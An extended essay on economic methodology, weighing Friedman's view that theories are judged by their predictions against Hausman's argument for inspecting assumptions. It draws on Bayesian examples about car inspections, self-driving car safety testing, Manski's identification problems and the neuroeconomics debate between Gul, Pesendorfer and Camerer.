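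Ahmed and Salow give a stranger exception. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. Somebody who glances at it can judge the hand's position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, two of which are even. If it is at 52, two of the three possibilities are odd. Either way, the glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look twice as likely as the right one. Someone who can pay 60 cents to bet on either answer, with a return of $1 if they are right, would do better not to look, because looking would lead them to buy the losing bet. Whether this is a real exception depends on a disputed question about what a person learns from an inexact glance.

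A more practical limit is that Good's theorem is about what someone expects given their own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose the buyer trusts the mechanic as before, but the mechanic is a fraud who flags half of all cars at random. The buyer will take the train half the time for no reason, and the true expected cost rises from $117 to $158. Machlup had similar doubts about questionnaires. If economists think managers' answers are much more informative than they are, a free survey can leave them worse off than no survey.

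### What does a clean record show about rare failures?

The car in the example fails often enough for its record to be informative. A clean record is much less informative when failures are rare, and people often care most about a rare failure because it would be a disaster.

If something fails with probability r on each trial, independently of the other trials, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So after n trials with no failures, a 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% after 300 trips without a failure and about 15% after 20. By the same rule, an economic model that has gone 60 quarters without a serious error could still go badly wrong in 5% of quarters, or about once every five years.

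In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars going day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

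That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were about as dangerous as human drivers, and a company wanted to estimate their death rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Fleets are much larger than in 2016 and can cover these distances sooner, but the distances themselves depend only on the failure rate and the standard of proof.

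Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence that self-driving cars are safe, and that developers need other methods. Their calculation leaves out everything that engineers know about how a car works, so it gives the same result for a car whose emergency brakes were carefully checked as for one that nobody checked at all.

A 95% bound means that if the true rate were any higher than the bound, a clean record this long would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the true rate is lower. Calculating the probability that the car is safe also requires a prior probability, and evidence about the design is one source for it.

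### Combining design evidence with road tests

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how to do this cautiously. An ordinary Bayesian has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which a safety engineer can rarely justify. But the engineer may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, takes a few statements like this and finds the probability distribution consistent with them that gives the least reassuring answer.

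In their main example, the company has to show that its car causes deaths at no more than the human rate, m. Its design goal, g, is a hundred times lower. Before road testing, an assessor has confidence c that the car meets this goal. If there are no deaths in n miles, the least reassuring possibility is that a good car only just meets the goal, and a bad one is only just worse than human drivers. The odds that the car is safe enough are then:

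c/(1 − c) × ((1 − g)/(1 − m))ⁿ

This is Bayes' rule in odds form again. The design evidence sets the starting odds, and the clean miles, those driven without a death, supply the likelihood ratio. An assessor who starts at 90% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95%, while one who starts at 10% needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as the RAND figure. Design evidence that raised an assessor's confidence from 50% to 90% would therefore reduce the number of clean miles needed by about 204 million.

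Much depends here on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from backup systems that do a simple job, such as stopping the car safely, and that engineers can verify more easily than machine-learning software. They would also look at how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of dangerous faults. But if an assessor starts at 90% when the evidence supports only 10%, then after 69 million clean miles the assessor will report 95% confidence when only about 19% is justified. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, one of these researchers wrote that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on the confidence beforehand. The researcher still thought it more realistic to include that earlier confidence than to ignore it, since nobody would develop such a car without plenty of precautions.

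Strong design evidence can also make failures count more heavily against a car. Zhao and colleagues considered a company that wants to show that its fleet, which has had 43 deaths, has a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. The RAND method requires about 5 billion miles in total, while the conservative method, starting from 90% confidence in the design goal, requires about 79 billion. A car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so each death is strong evidence that the fleet's cars don't meet it.

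They also worked out what happens when the company moves to a new city, Hausman's case of a new use. The car has driven 69 million clean miles in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the car will be at least as safe in the second, it needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and at 80% about 170 million, which is more than twice what it needed in the first city. Clean miles in the first city can't rule out that the car will be less safe in the second, just as clean trips on ordinary roads couldn't rule out a fault that shows only in the mountains. Evidence about how the car works and how the cities differ could reduce that doubt and avoid most of the extra driving. The same calculation applies when a company replaces the car's software.

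In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined how much detail a track record needs. They studied a monitor that either lets a self-driving car carry out its next move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. They supposed that an assessor has reached 95% confidence in the monitor after a long run without failures, and that the monitor then fails once.

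If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, the assessor can get back to 95% confidence after enough further successes. But that recovery is possible only because the log omits this detail. Suppose the log records a false alarm, and the assessor's only firm belief about the monitor's limits is that its total failure rate can't be zero. For all the assessor knows, a good monitor never raises false alarms and fails only by missing dangers. In that case, the false alarm would prove that this monitor isn't a good one. Because the assessor can't rule this out, the conservative confidence falls to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it.

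Knowing more about how such monitors fail solves this problem. If the assessor has reason to believe that even a very good monitor sometimes makes both kinds of mistake, one false alarm no longer rules out that the monitor is good, and a finite run of successes is enough to restore the lost confidence. Salako and Muhammad suggest that this knowledge could come from earlier tests of the same monitor or from studies of similar ones. They cite tests of pedestrian detectors, in which even the best systems still missed some people and reported people who weren't there.

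## What do those who judge theories by prediction reply?

### What Friedman had already conceded

Friedman's defenders can object that he never told economists to ignore a theory's assumptions. In the fourth part of his essay, he wrote that economists can use assumptions to state a theory briefly, to help specify where it should work, and sometimes to test it indirectly.

Friedman's example of an indirect test was basing-point pricing, in which sellers in different places all charge as if they had shipped their goods from one town. In the American steel industry's version, a Chicago mill charged a Chicago customer for imaginary freight from Pittsburgh. An economist might assume that sellers will seek profit by any means, including monopoly, and predict that they will price this way when freight is expensive and open price agreements are illegal. A prosecutor trying to prove a conspiracy is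 interested in the sellers' aims themselves, and will look for letters and memoranda. Friedman wrote that if a theory succeeds for one of these purposes, it deserves more confidence for the other, to a degree that depends on how closely related the two kinds of phenomena are.

So Friedman would have counted the cartel's letters as some evidence that the theory predicts prices well, and reading such letters is about as close as an economist can get to looking under the hood. He also thought that economists would accept a new hypothesis based on self-interest after fewer successes than sociologists would, because economists had seen the same assumption work elsewhere. In Bayesian terms, he let an assumption's record in other theories help set the starting odds for a new theory. He even recommended questionnaires as a source of new hypotheses. On this reading, he and Hausman disagree only about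 how much weight to give to inspecting a theory's assumptions.

Friedman added much of this late. According to Picchio, in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, Daniel Hammond compared two early drafts, from about the summer of 1948 and about the autumn of 1952, and found that the fourth part was completely new in the later one. Hammond attributed its milder position to criticism from Burns and Stigler. *Early drafts of Friedman's methodology essay* (Hammond, 2009) reports that Friedman said in a 1988 interview that he didn't really remember why he had written it.

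Friedman may still have meant what he added late, and he chose to publish it. But Picchio thinks that the fourth part makes it impossible to read the whole essay as consistent, and that the second and third parts, which contain the stricter rule, have influenced economists most.

Hausman quoted the passage about indirect evidence in a footnote, and thought it still gave too little weight to phenomena remote from the ones a theory is meant to explain. How much weight they get depends on what counts as "related". Friedman judged this by whether single theories had explained similarly varied phenomena before. A mechanic would look at what causes what. The thickness of a brake pad has little in common with a crash on a mountain road, but it matters because a thin pad can cause a crash. Similarly, a manager's pricing rule is a different sort of thing from a price, but it produces the price. If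 causes count as closely related to their effects, Friedman's own principle gives a lot of weight to evidence about managers, and he has to give up his claim that checking assumptions adds nothing to checking predictions.

### The pin theory of the business cycle

Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, goes further and reads Friedman as a "causal realist", someone who thinks science should discover the true mechanisms behind what we observe. Hoover draws most of his evidence from Friedman's work with the economic historian Anna Schwartz on how the amount of money in an economy affects business.

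In 1963, after presenting their statistics on money and business cycles, Friedman and Schwartz imagined that somebody had found equally good statistics for dressmakers' pins. In their example, pin production peaks well before each boom ends and bottoms out well before each slump ends, and the size of its swings closely matches that of the swings in business. They wrote that this would persuade nobody to adopt a pin theory of the business cycle. Friedman and Schwartz expected large effects to have large causes, and pins are a trivial part of the economy. They could think of ways for money to affect business but none for pins. They added that no serious student of business cycles had ever suggested a pin theory.

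The two theories have equally good records in this story, so the records can't be the reason to prefer the theory about money. Friedman and Schwartz's first two reasons are about how the parts of an economy work, which is what a mechanic would look at. Their appeal to what serious students had suggested is weaker, since those students may have overlooked something.

Hoover thinks it is "too easy and too lazy" to say simply that Friedman broke his own rule. On his reading, Friedman called an assumption unrealistic when it left out details, such as the colour of a wheat trader's eyes, not when it was wrong about the main mechanism. Hoover adds that Friedman allowed assumptions to gain support from their consequences. He compares this with Bertrand Russell's remark that physicists believe Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, because of their consequences, not because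 they are obvious.

Hoover's reading fits Friedman's economic research better than it fits the essay. To interpret the essay, he assumes that Friedman shared the method of the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall, and says he won't try to persuade anyone of this. The example of the leaves is also hard for him to explain. Saying that a leaf seeks sunlight gets the mechanism wrong, so it isn't a simplified description of a real leaf. Friedman did prefer the biological explanation, that leaves grow more densely where there is more sun. But he said he preferred it because it belonged to a more general theory, not because its assumptions were more realistic.

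If Hoover is right, Friedman and Hausman largely agree, and Hausman is criticizing a common misreading of Friedman. Hoover accepts that most economists took Friedman's essay as a reason not to worry about whether assumptions are true.

### Boland's defence of instrumentalism

The economist Lawrence Boland defended the position that economists took Friedman to hold. In 1979 he argued that Friedman was an instrumentalist and that the critics had not refuted instrumentalism. They had objected that theories with unrealistic assumptions aren't true or don't explain anything, but an instrumentalist doesn't claim that theories are true or explanatory. To refute instrumentalism, a critic would have to show that it fails by its own standard, which is usefulness. In *Methodology*, Hirsch and De Marchi (1984) quote Boland as describing theories, on this view, as "convenient and useful ways of (logically)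 generating" successful predictions.

Logic supports part of this reply. The argument "All Canadian cities are on the coast, Vancouver is a Canadian city, so Vancouver is on the coast" is valid, and it has a false premise and a true conclusion. So showing that an assumption is false doesn't show that the predictions derived from it are false. Hirsch and De Marchi report that, in Boland's account of Friedman, none of a theory's assumptions has to be true.

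But a false assumption does take away a reason for trusting the next prediction. Someone who had used the argument about Canadian cities for Vancouver, Halifax and Victoria would have been right three times, but they could still see from a map that Calgary is inland and that the argument would fail there. The map doesn't prove that the next prediction is false, since the next city might be another port, but it shows that a failure is much more likely than they would expect from the three successes.

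Hausman built his argument to meet Boland's challenge. He agreed with Boland that Friedman wasn't a standard instrumentalist. Because he had granted Friedman's goal, he could argue that economists who ignore a theory's assumptions do worse by Boland's own standard, usefulness, so an instrumentalist can't dismiss his argument as a demand for truth. Good's theorem supports him when examining the assumptions takes no money or effort.

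A follower of Boland could answer that inspecting a theory's assumptions takes time, and that an economist might learn more by testing another prediction instead. This is a good instrumentalist reason to skip some inspections. But to decide which ones to skip, an economist has to estimate how much each would improve the predictions, and the estimate makes no sense if assumptions are irrelevant.

Hirsch and De Marchi object to Boland for a different reason. They think Friedman was closer to the American philosopher John Dewey, who was also an instrumentalist but wanted inquiry to start from careful observation. Friedman wrote that a theorist starts with a set of related facts "as full and comprehensive as possible", and he spent years collecting such facts. They think he wanted to find regularities first and explain them afterwards. An economist who works in this order will eventually need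 to examine a theory's assumptions.

### Is truth redundant once a theory is useful?

The philosopher Julian Reiss defends instrumentalism on broader grounds. *Idealization and the Aims of Economics* (Reiss 2012) starts from the observation that all models are false, which he thinks is hard to reconcile with the view that science aims at truth, even partial or approximate truth. He then gives three arguments for instrumentalism: truth is redundant once we have usefulness, there is something disturbing about causal structure, and it is better to do what one can than to pursue the unattainable.

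The map of the London Underground helps to show why a theory might not need to be true. It gets distances and directions wrong, but passengers find their way with it. If they knew it would always get them to the right station, they would gain nothing as passengers from a more accurate map. Similarly, if economists had a model that was certain to always give the right answer, they would gain nothing in using it from making it more realistic.

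Hausman can agree with all of this, because he said the same about a buyer who knows everything a car will ever do. But the reply applies only once we know how useful a model will be. Before then, the truth about how it works is evidence of its usefulness. A tourist who uses the Underground map to decide whether to walk from Leicester Square to Covent Garden may take a train to travel less than 300 metres. Someone who knows that the designer straightened the lines and evened out the gaps between stations will know not to use the map for this, even if it has always worked for their train journeys.

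Usefulness can also mean two different things. Hausman compares a barometer, which helps people anticipate the weather, with a hammer, which helps them act. Suppose storms come on 10% of all days, but on 75% of days when a barometer reads low. Someone who sees a low reading should then expect a storm, but if they push the needle down themselves, the probability stays at 10%, because the needle doesn't affect the weather. Nobody could learn this difference from a century of readings taken without interference, but anyone who understood how a barometer works would expect it.

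Hausman concludes that we need to know stable correlations to predict outcomes, but need to know causes to control them. His economic example is the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment that broke down when governments tried to exploit it. Friedman wanted to know what a tax or a change in the money supply would do. Hausman thinks this committed him to looking for causes, despite what he wrote about prediction.

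Reiss's doubts about causal structure still have some force here, because we can know that something has an effect without knowing how. A government can introduce a job-training scheme in fifty towns chosen at random, leave fifty others alone and compare employment a year later. If the difference is large enough, the government has learned that the scheme works without learning why, much as a buyer might drive the car up the mountain without looking under the hood. So the need to control events is a reason to look for causes, but not always a reason to look for the mechanisms behind them. Where economists can run such trials but can't work out the mechanism, Reiss's advice to do what one can is sensible.

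The government learns less from the trial about what will happen in another country or ten years later. If the scheme worked because local factories were short of welders, it may do nothing where factories have enough of them. Friedman and Schwartz faced a similar problem. They were confident that money affected incomes but had "little confidence in our knowledge of the transmission mechanism", the steps by which it did so. In a passage that Hoover quotes, they wrote that they wanted to specify the mechanism in enough detail to make reasonably accurate predictions about many other economic variables.

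### Finding the faulty part

Knowing about mechanisms also helps with repairs. *Friedman's Permanent Income Hypothesis as an Example of Diagnostic Reasoning* (1992) borrows a definition of diagnosis from research on artificial intelligence. The reasoning starts with a description of how a system behaves when all its parts work normally, and an observation that conflicts with that description. A diagnosis is a set of parts that, if faulty, could account for the conflict. The paper finds examples of this reasoning in Friedman's 1957 book on consumer spending.

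The central puzzle of that book shows how it works. Suppose a theory claims both that households spend a fixed share of their income and that the income they go by is what they earned this year. The theory implies that rich and poor households spend the same share of this year's income, but surveys show that households with high incomes in a given year spend a smaller share. Either claim could be wrong.

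Friedman blamed the second part. He proposed that people plan their spending around their *permanent income*, roughly what they expect to earn in a normal year. Imagine a household that normally earns $50,000 and always spends $45,000, or 90% of that. In a lucky year it earns $60,000 and spends 75% of that year's income. In an unlucky year it earns $40,000 and spends 112.5%. A survey of many such households will make it look as if people save a larger share as they get richer, even though no household has changed its habits.

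The example suits Hausman because Friedman fixed the theory by replacing an assumption about how households think with one he considered better. Hoover points out that Friedman then used his estimates of permanent income in his theory of the demand for money. Someone who thought permanent income was a real part of the economy, rather than a convenient fiction, would use it this way.

But an economist can test this diagnosis with records of income and spending, without asking households how they plan. If Friedman was right, the share of income spent should vary more with the year's income among farmers, whose earnings depend on the harvest, than among people with steady salaries. So someone who trusts only predictions can sometimes find a faulty part by making more predictions. This depends on finding groups that differ in the relevant way. If everyone's income varied equally, comparing farmers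 with salaried workers would not test the diagnosis, and an economist might have to ask people what they expected to earn.

### What if the mechanic is unreliable?

The most serious objection is that economists may have nothing like a mechanic's knowledge of engines. An economist who discovers that managers don't calculate marginal cost may not know how this affects prices.

Friedman's discussion of falling bodies shows how inspecting assumptions can mislead. The air is much thinner at 30,000 feet than at sea level, so the formula's assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth there. Someone who judged the formula by the realism of this assumption would wrongly trust it more for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at that height than for one dropped from a roof. The formula predicts that the ball from the aeroplane will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and reach 800 feet per second.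 A real ball stops gaining speed long before it is moving that fast, while the ball from the roof lands almost exactly when the formula predicts.

Friedman concluded that nobody can tell from a theory's assumptions where it works. But a physicist who knows that air resistance grows with speed can see that the prediction for the long drop will be inaccurate, because the ball has time to get fast. Inspecting the assumption misleads people when they have no theory of how its falsity affects the result. Hirsch and De Marchi point out that Friedman would have liked a theory of competition and monopoly that did for economics what the theory of friction had done for physics. Without one, he thought economists should make the most of what they had.

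Likelihood ratios show how much of Hausman's argument still holds without such a theory. In the earlier calculations, a bad report from the good mechanic had a ratio of 9. If a mechanic fails every used car because its parts are worn, his reports have a ratio of 1 and are worthless. Friedman was right about critics who reject every theory with unrealistic assumptions. All theories have such assumptions, so these critics are like the mechanic who fails every car.

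A mediocre mechanic, who flags 60% of faulty cars and 40% of sound ones, falls between these extremes. Suppose the fault shows only on mountain roads, so the chance of a fault is still 20% after any number of ordinary trips. A bad report raises it to 27% and a clean one lowers it to 14%. As before, a breakdown costs $2,000 and the train costs $200. Without an inspection, the buyer takes the train, because the expected cost of driving is $216. After a clean report, which comes up 56% of the time, the expected cost of driving falls to $160 and the buyer drives. This inspection is worth about $22, while the good mechanic's is worth about $114.

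So even a mediocre mechanic's inspection is relevant, as long as his reports are at all more likely for one kind of car than for the other. Hausman also held that economists must look under the hood, but whether they must depends on how much effort it takes and how much they learn. Six mediocre mechanics who each found a fault independently would be more convincing together than the good one, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 11. But sixty managers who misread the same question in the same way provide little more evidence than one.

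The buyer also has to know roughly how good the mechanic is, as the example of the fraud showed. Likewise, to know how far to trust surveys, economists would need to know how often theories fail when surveys have contradicted their assumptions, and how often they fail when surveys have supported them. Friedman could fairly say that economists would then be relying on predictions again. But these would be the predictions of other theories, and economists could use that record to learn something about a new theory before anyone had tested it.

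Friedman may have had personal reasons for doubting that economists could have such knowledge. Boumans (2024), in *Analysis without Theory*, traces Friedman's views on method to his work at the Statistical Research Group during the Second World War, where he had to analyse what he called "lousy data", produced under conditions nobody clearly understood. Such data make it hard to test a theory's assumptions, but they also make it hard to test its predictions, so they are not a reason to rely on predictive record alone.

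Sometimes the link between a part and its performance is too obvious to need a theory. Suppose an economist predicts that a bakery will charge a café more for bread as soon as the price of flour rises, but their contract turns out to fix the price of bread until January. We can see that the prediction will probably fail without a general theory of bakeries. The missing theory matters more for the kind of question Friedman and Lester were arguing about, such as how thousands of managers who don't calculate marginal cost affect prices across a whole market.

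### Theories that data can't separate

Both sides have to decide what to do when several theories fit the evidence equally well. Friedman admitted that his criteria, simplicity and fruitfulness, left the choice partly arbitrary. The econometrician Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, complains that Friedman never explained why anyone has to choose one theory, and never considered giving the predictions of every plausible theory that fits the evidence.

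For example, suppose a government plans a fixed annual licence fee for bakeries. If bakeries maximise profit, they will leave their prices alone in the short run, but if they add a percentage to average cost, they will charge more. As with the cigarette makers, economists can't tell from past taxes on each loaf which rule bakeries follow. An economist who follows Manski would report that the price will either stay the same or rise, rather than pick the simpler theory.

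The government can still make a decision. Suppose it can compensate poor customers for more expensive bread at a cost of $3 million, and leaving them without help would do $10 million of harm if prices rose. If it pays and prices stay the same, it has wasted $3 million. If it doesn't pay and prices rise, the result is $7 million worse than if it had paid. One rule Manski recommends, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose worst shortfall is smallest, so the government should pay.

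No further evidence about taxes on loaves would help the government choose better. Econometricians call uncertainty that would remain however large the sample became an identification problem, and distinguish it from uncertainty that shrinks as the sample grows. A buyer has an identification problem when a car's fault shows only on mountain roads, and the government has one with the two theories of bakeries. Manski's general formula is "assumptions + data → conclusions". If the data can't separate two theories, the prediction depends on which assumptions are credible, and this favours Hausman. One of Manski's examples also favours him. Past observations alone can't show that green objects will stay green, but a scientist who knows what colour is physically, and assumes that the physical properties of objects are stable, can reasonably expect it.

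However, Manski doesn't say that inspection is the way to find credible assumptions. He treats credibility as a matter of subjective belief that may defy definition. His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusions, which is a reason for caution among those who want more realistic theories. A detailed account of how managers set prices may be more realistic than "firms maximise profit", but it can also make many more claims that might be wrong, so its predictions aren't necessarily safer.

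Manski's method for missing data offers a cautious way to use a poor inspection. Of the 58 firms in Lester's survey, 15 didn't answer his main question, and four of the 43 that did mentioned cutting output. The share among all 58 is:

(4/43 × 43/58) + (x × 15/58)

where x is the unknown share among the 15. It has to lie between 0 and 1, so between 7% and 33% of the firms would have mentioned cutting output. The same calculation for greater efficiency, which 35 firms mentioned, gives between 60% and 86%. So whatever the silent firms thought, more of the 58 would have named efficiency than lower output. This says nothing about the manufacturers who sent no usable reply, or about whether any of the firms would have done what they said.

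## What if the theory makes no claim about the parts?

Lester asked managers how they ran their firms, and "firms maximise profit" sounds like a claim about how they do so. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a version of Friedman's view in which economic theory makes no claims of this kind. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argued against neuroeconomists, who use brain scans and other bodily measurements to study economic choices. They held that evidence about the brain can't refute economic models, because the models make no assumptions about the brain.

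This goes further than Friedman did. He admitted that the theory about leaves seeking sunlight has a false implication, but set it aside because the theory was meant to explain something else. Gul and Pesendorfer deny that economic models have any implications about the brain. If they are right, Hausman's argument gives no reason to test those models against evidence about the brain.

### Preferences defined by choices

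Their argument rests on *revealed preference*, the practice of defining what people prefer by what they choose. We would ordinarily say that Ann buys tea because she prefers it to coffee. Under this definition, "Ann prefers tea to coffee" means only that she would choose tea if she could have either. A *utility function* then gives each option a number, with higher numbers for the options she would choose. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as writing that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous".

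The theory still has content, because a person's choices can conflict with each other. Suppose bread costs $1 a loaf and cheese $2 a piece, and Ann spends $10 on two loaves and four pieces of cheese. She could have bought six loaves and two pieces of cheese for the same money. The next week bread costs $2 and cheese $1, and she spends $14 on six loaves and two pieces of cheese. Her first basket would now have cost only $8, leaving $6 for more of both. If Ann always wants more food, no fixed ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

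Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some well-behaved utility function would produce a finite list of purchases exactly when the list is free of such conflicts, including ones that run through a chain of several baskets. An economist can check Ann's purchases for these conflicts from her receipts alone, and a brain scan couldn't change the result.

### Gul and Pesendorfer's argument

Picchio quotes their central claim, which they make in a single sentence. With its supporting steps filled in, the argument runs:

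1. Economists define preference and utility by choices, so an economic model consists of claims about what people choose.
2. Such a model contains no assumptions about the physiology of the brain, and no conclusions about the brain follow from it.
3. Evidence can refute a model only by contradicting something that the model assumes or implies.
4. So evidence about the brain can't refute an economic model.

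The slides for a talk on Gul's joint work with Pesendorfer, *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, accuse neuroeconomists of treating the standard model as a model of the brain and of assuming that brain science can supply the numbers in a utility function. They illustrate the problem by comparing two uses of "risk aversion". A group of neuroeconomists wrote that fear drives much risk-averse behaviour, and that the fear comes largely from the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. A finance textbook calls people risk-averse if their utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Someone who takes a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100 is behaving as the textbook describes, whether or not they feel any fear, so a brain scan that found no fear would not show that the textbook was wrong about them.

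Gul and Pesendorfer accepted that economists could take ideas from psychology. In earlier work they had modelled someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but expects to crave a hamburger by noon. That person may choose a vegetarian restaurant so that hamburgers won't be on the menu. Someone who felt no temptation would have no such reason to give up an option, so an economist can look for evidence of temptation in the choice of restaurant without measuring cravings.

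They thought economists should treat every psychological idea this way. If a theory based on non-choice evidence makes new predictions about behaviour, economists can test them by observing choices. If it makes none, the change is "vacuous". Either way, they wrote, the evidence that inspired the theory becomes irrelevant once economists have worked out what it predicts.

The slides apply this standard to a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people dislike falling short of a reference point, as when someone gives up a mug they had come to think of as theirs. According to a theorem in the slides, this theory allows the same patterns of choice as the usual theory without the requirement that rankings be *transitive*. For example, a person might choose A over B and B over C, yet be just as willing to take C as A. The feeling of loss is central to Kőszegi and Rabin's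 account, but it doesn't change this set of possible patterns.

### Do economists use only choices?

Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006), accepted that findings in one field can't contradict an unrelated field. A study of cats, for example, can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that Gul and Pesendorfer came close to making economics a separate subject by definition. The neuroeconomist Colin Camerer made a similar complaint in *The case for mindful economics*. He thought part of their case just defined economics to exclude everything except choices, and that nobody can argue with a definition.

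Choices are also hard to interpret without knowing what people believe. A diner who orders mushroom soup thinking it is tomato hasn't shown a preference for mushroom, and a restaurant that assumes otherwise may predict the next order wrongly. Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that the diner chose "the soup I take to be tomato", but an economist would then have to find out what the diner believed the soup was.

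Schipper gives another argument against the idea that choices are enough. Suppose a black box picks x when it could have had y. By Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of welfare, x is better for whatever is in the box. Then somebody opens the box and finds a machine. Schipper thinks most economists would no longer say that x was better for it, which means they had been relying on a fact about the contents. They couldn't have learned this fact from choices, because if there are finitely many options, a programmer can store a person's choice from every possible menu in a machine, and the machine will then choose exactly as the person does.

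He also proves that no general procedure can determine, for every machine, whether its choices satisfy a given list of consistency rules, because some machines run forever without choosing. This gives limited support to those who want to look inside, since the proof covers procedures that read a machine's program as well as those that watch what it picks. Schipper's simpler point does show that economists use facts other than choices when they decide whose welfare counts, a problem that resembles the question of whether an AI system's aims are anything beyond its behaviour. But it doesn't show that such facts help to predict choices, which is what an instrumentalist wants to know.

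### Contradicting a model and doubting its next prediction

Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right, their conclusion doesn't settle whether brain data should change our confidence in a model's next prediction. The prediction "This house will be standing next year" contains no claim about termites, so finding termites in the beams doesn't contradict it, but the termites are a good reason to expect the house to fall.

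The same can happen with a model of choice. Suppose that on forty shopping trips Dana has bought whichever pack of rice cost least per gram. An economist models her as someone who always does this, and the model doesn't include how she does it. On every trip, the pack she bought also had "value pack" printed on the front. Dana may compare prices, or she may just look for those words. This week the shop raised the price of the value pack, so the small pack is now cheaper per gram. The model predicts that she will switch to the small pack.

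Suppose the economist thinks Dana is equally likely to compare prices or to go by the label. The forty trips don't show which she does, because she would have bought the same packs either way. If she compares prices, there is a 95% chance that she will switch this week, and if she goes by the label, there is a 5% chance. The model's prediction therefore has a 50% chance of being right.

Suppose Dana wore an eye-tracking camera on her last trip. A shopper who compares prices has a 10% chance of finishing a trip without looking at a price, while a shopper who goes by the label has an 80% chance. If the camera shows that Dana never looked at a price, the chance that she compares them falls to 11%, and the chance that the model is right this week falls to 15%. If she did look, the chance that the model is right rises to 79%. Either recording should change how much the economist trusts the model,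 even though neither would contradict it.

The eye-tracking evidence is relevant because the economist knows that people who compare prices usually look at them, even though this fact isn't in the model. Studies of cats have no bearing on prime numbers because nobody knows of a similar connection between cats and primes. Choices are connected to the brain, since people make them with it, but economists may know too little about the connection to use it.

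Kőszegi and Rabin can make a similar reply to the theorem about their theory. The theorem shows which patterns of choice are possible, but a forecaster also wants to know which are likely. Kőszegi and Rabin wanted to use psychology to decide what people experience as a loss. If psychology shows that people get attached to their mugs but not to their banknotes, that helps an economist predict which one they will be reluctant to trade.

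Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that the economist should wait and see which pack Dana buys. Her purchase would be better evidence than any number of eye movements, and might well make them unnecessary. But the shop has to order its rice before she buys. Camerer makes this point about new products. A company or a regulator may need to forecast demand for a genetically engineered food before anyone can buy it, and past choices of other foods may be a poor guide.

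Hausman's *Mindless or mindful economics* (2008) assessed the dispute in the same handbook that published Gul and Pesendorfer's paper. In 1992 he had distinguished what makes a theory good from what counts as evidence that it is good, and that distinction applies here with little change. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of preference determines what the model is about, but not what can be evidence for the model.

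### Camerer's case for looking

Camerer compares neuroeconomics to a change in the theory of the firm. Until the 1970s, economists mostly treated a firm as a device that turned labour and capital into products. Later they modelled the contracts among its shareholders, managers and workers, while still using the simpler theory where it was good enough. Camerer wants to treat a person the same way, as something with parts that interact.

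Camerer also thinks economists produce theories faster than they collect the data to choose between them. His example is *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of betting when the odds are unknown. Many people would rather bet on the temperature in New York, which they know something about, than on the temperature in Tajikistan. About a dozen theories explain the basic pattern. If two of them explain people's choices equally well, he would give more weight to the one that fits the brain data.

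In a chapter for an anthology that Hausman edited, Camerer describes an experiment on this by Hsu and colleagues (2005). They asked people to value bets with known and unknown odds while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The researchers then estimated a number γ from each person's choices. The person acts as if an event's probability were p^γ, where p is its known probability or, if the odds are unknown, the probability it would have if every possibility were equally likely. Someone with γ = 1 doesn't mind ambiguity, while someone with γ = 1.5 treats an ambiguous 50% chance like a 35% chance, because 0.5^1.5 is about 0.35.

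People with a higher γ also tended to show more extra activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eye sockets, during the ambiguous bets. The correlation was 0.55, so differences in this activity statistically accounted for about 30% of the variation in γ. Extending the fitted line to someone with no activity there gave a γ of 0.85. The experimenters also tested patients with damage to this area and estimated a γ of 0.82 from the patients' choices. These patients treated an ambiguous 50% chance like one of about 57%, compared with about 55% predicted from the scans.

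In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer presents this as a successful prediction of later choices, and as an answer to Gul and Pesendorfer's complaint that neuroeconomists had never observed a choice parameter through brain imaging. But in the anthology he says he would love to call it a real prediction and can't, because the two studies ran in parallel. A close match that nobody predicted beforehand is weaker evidence, since researchers tend to notice matches and overlook misses. The match also doesn't directly help forecast what healthy people will buy.

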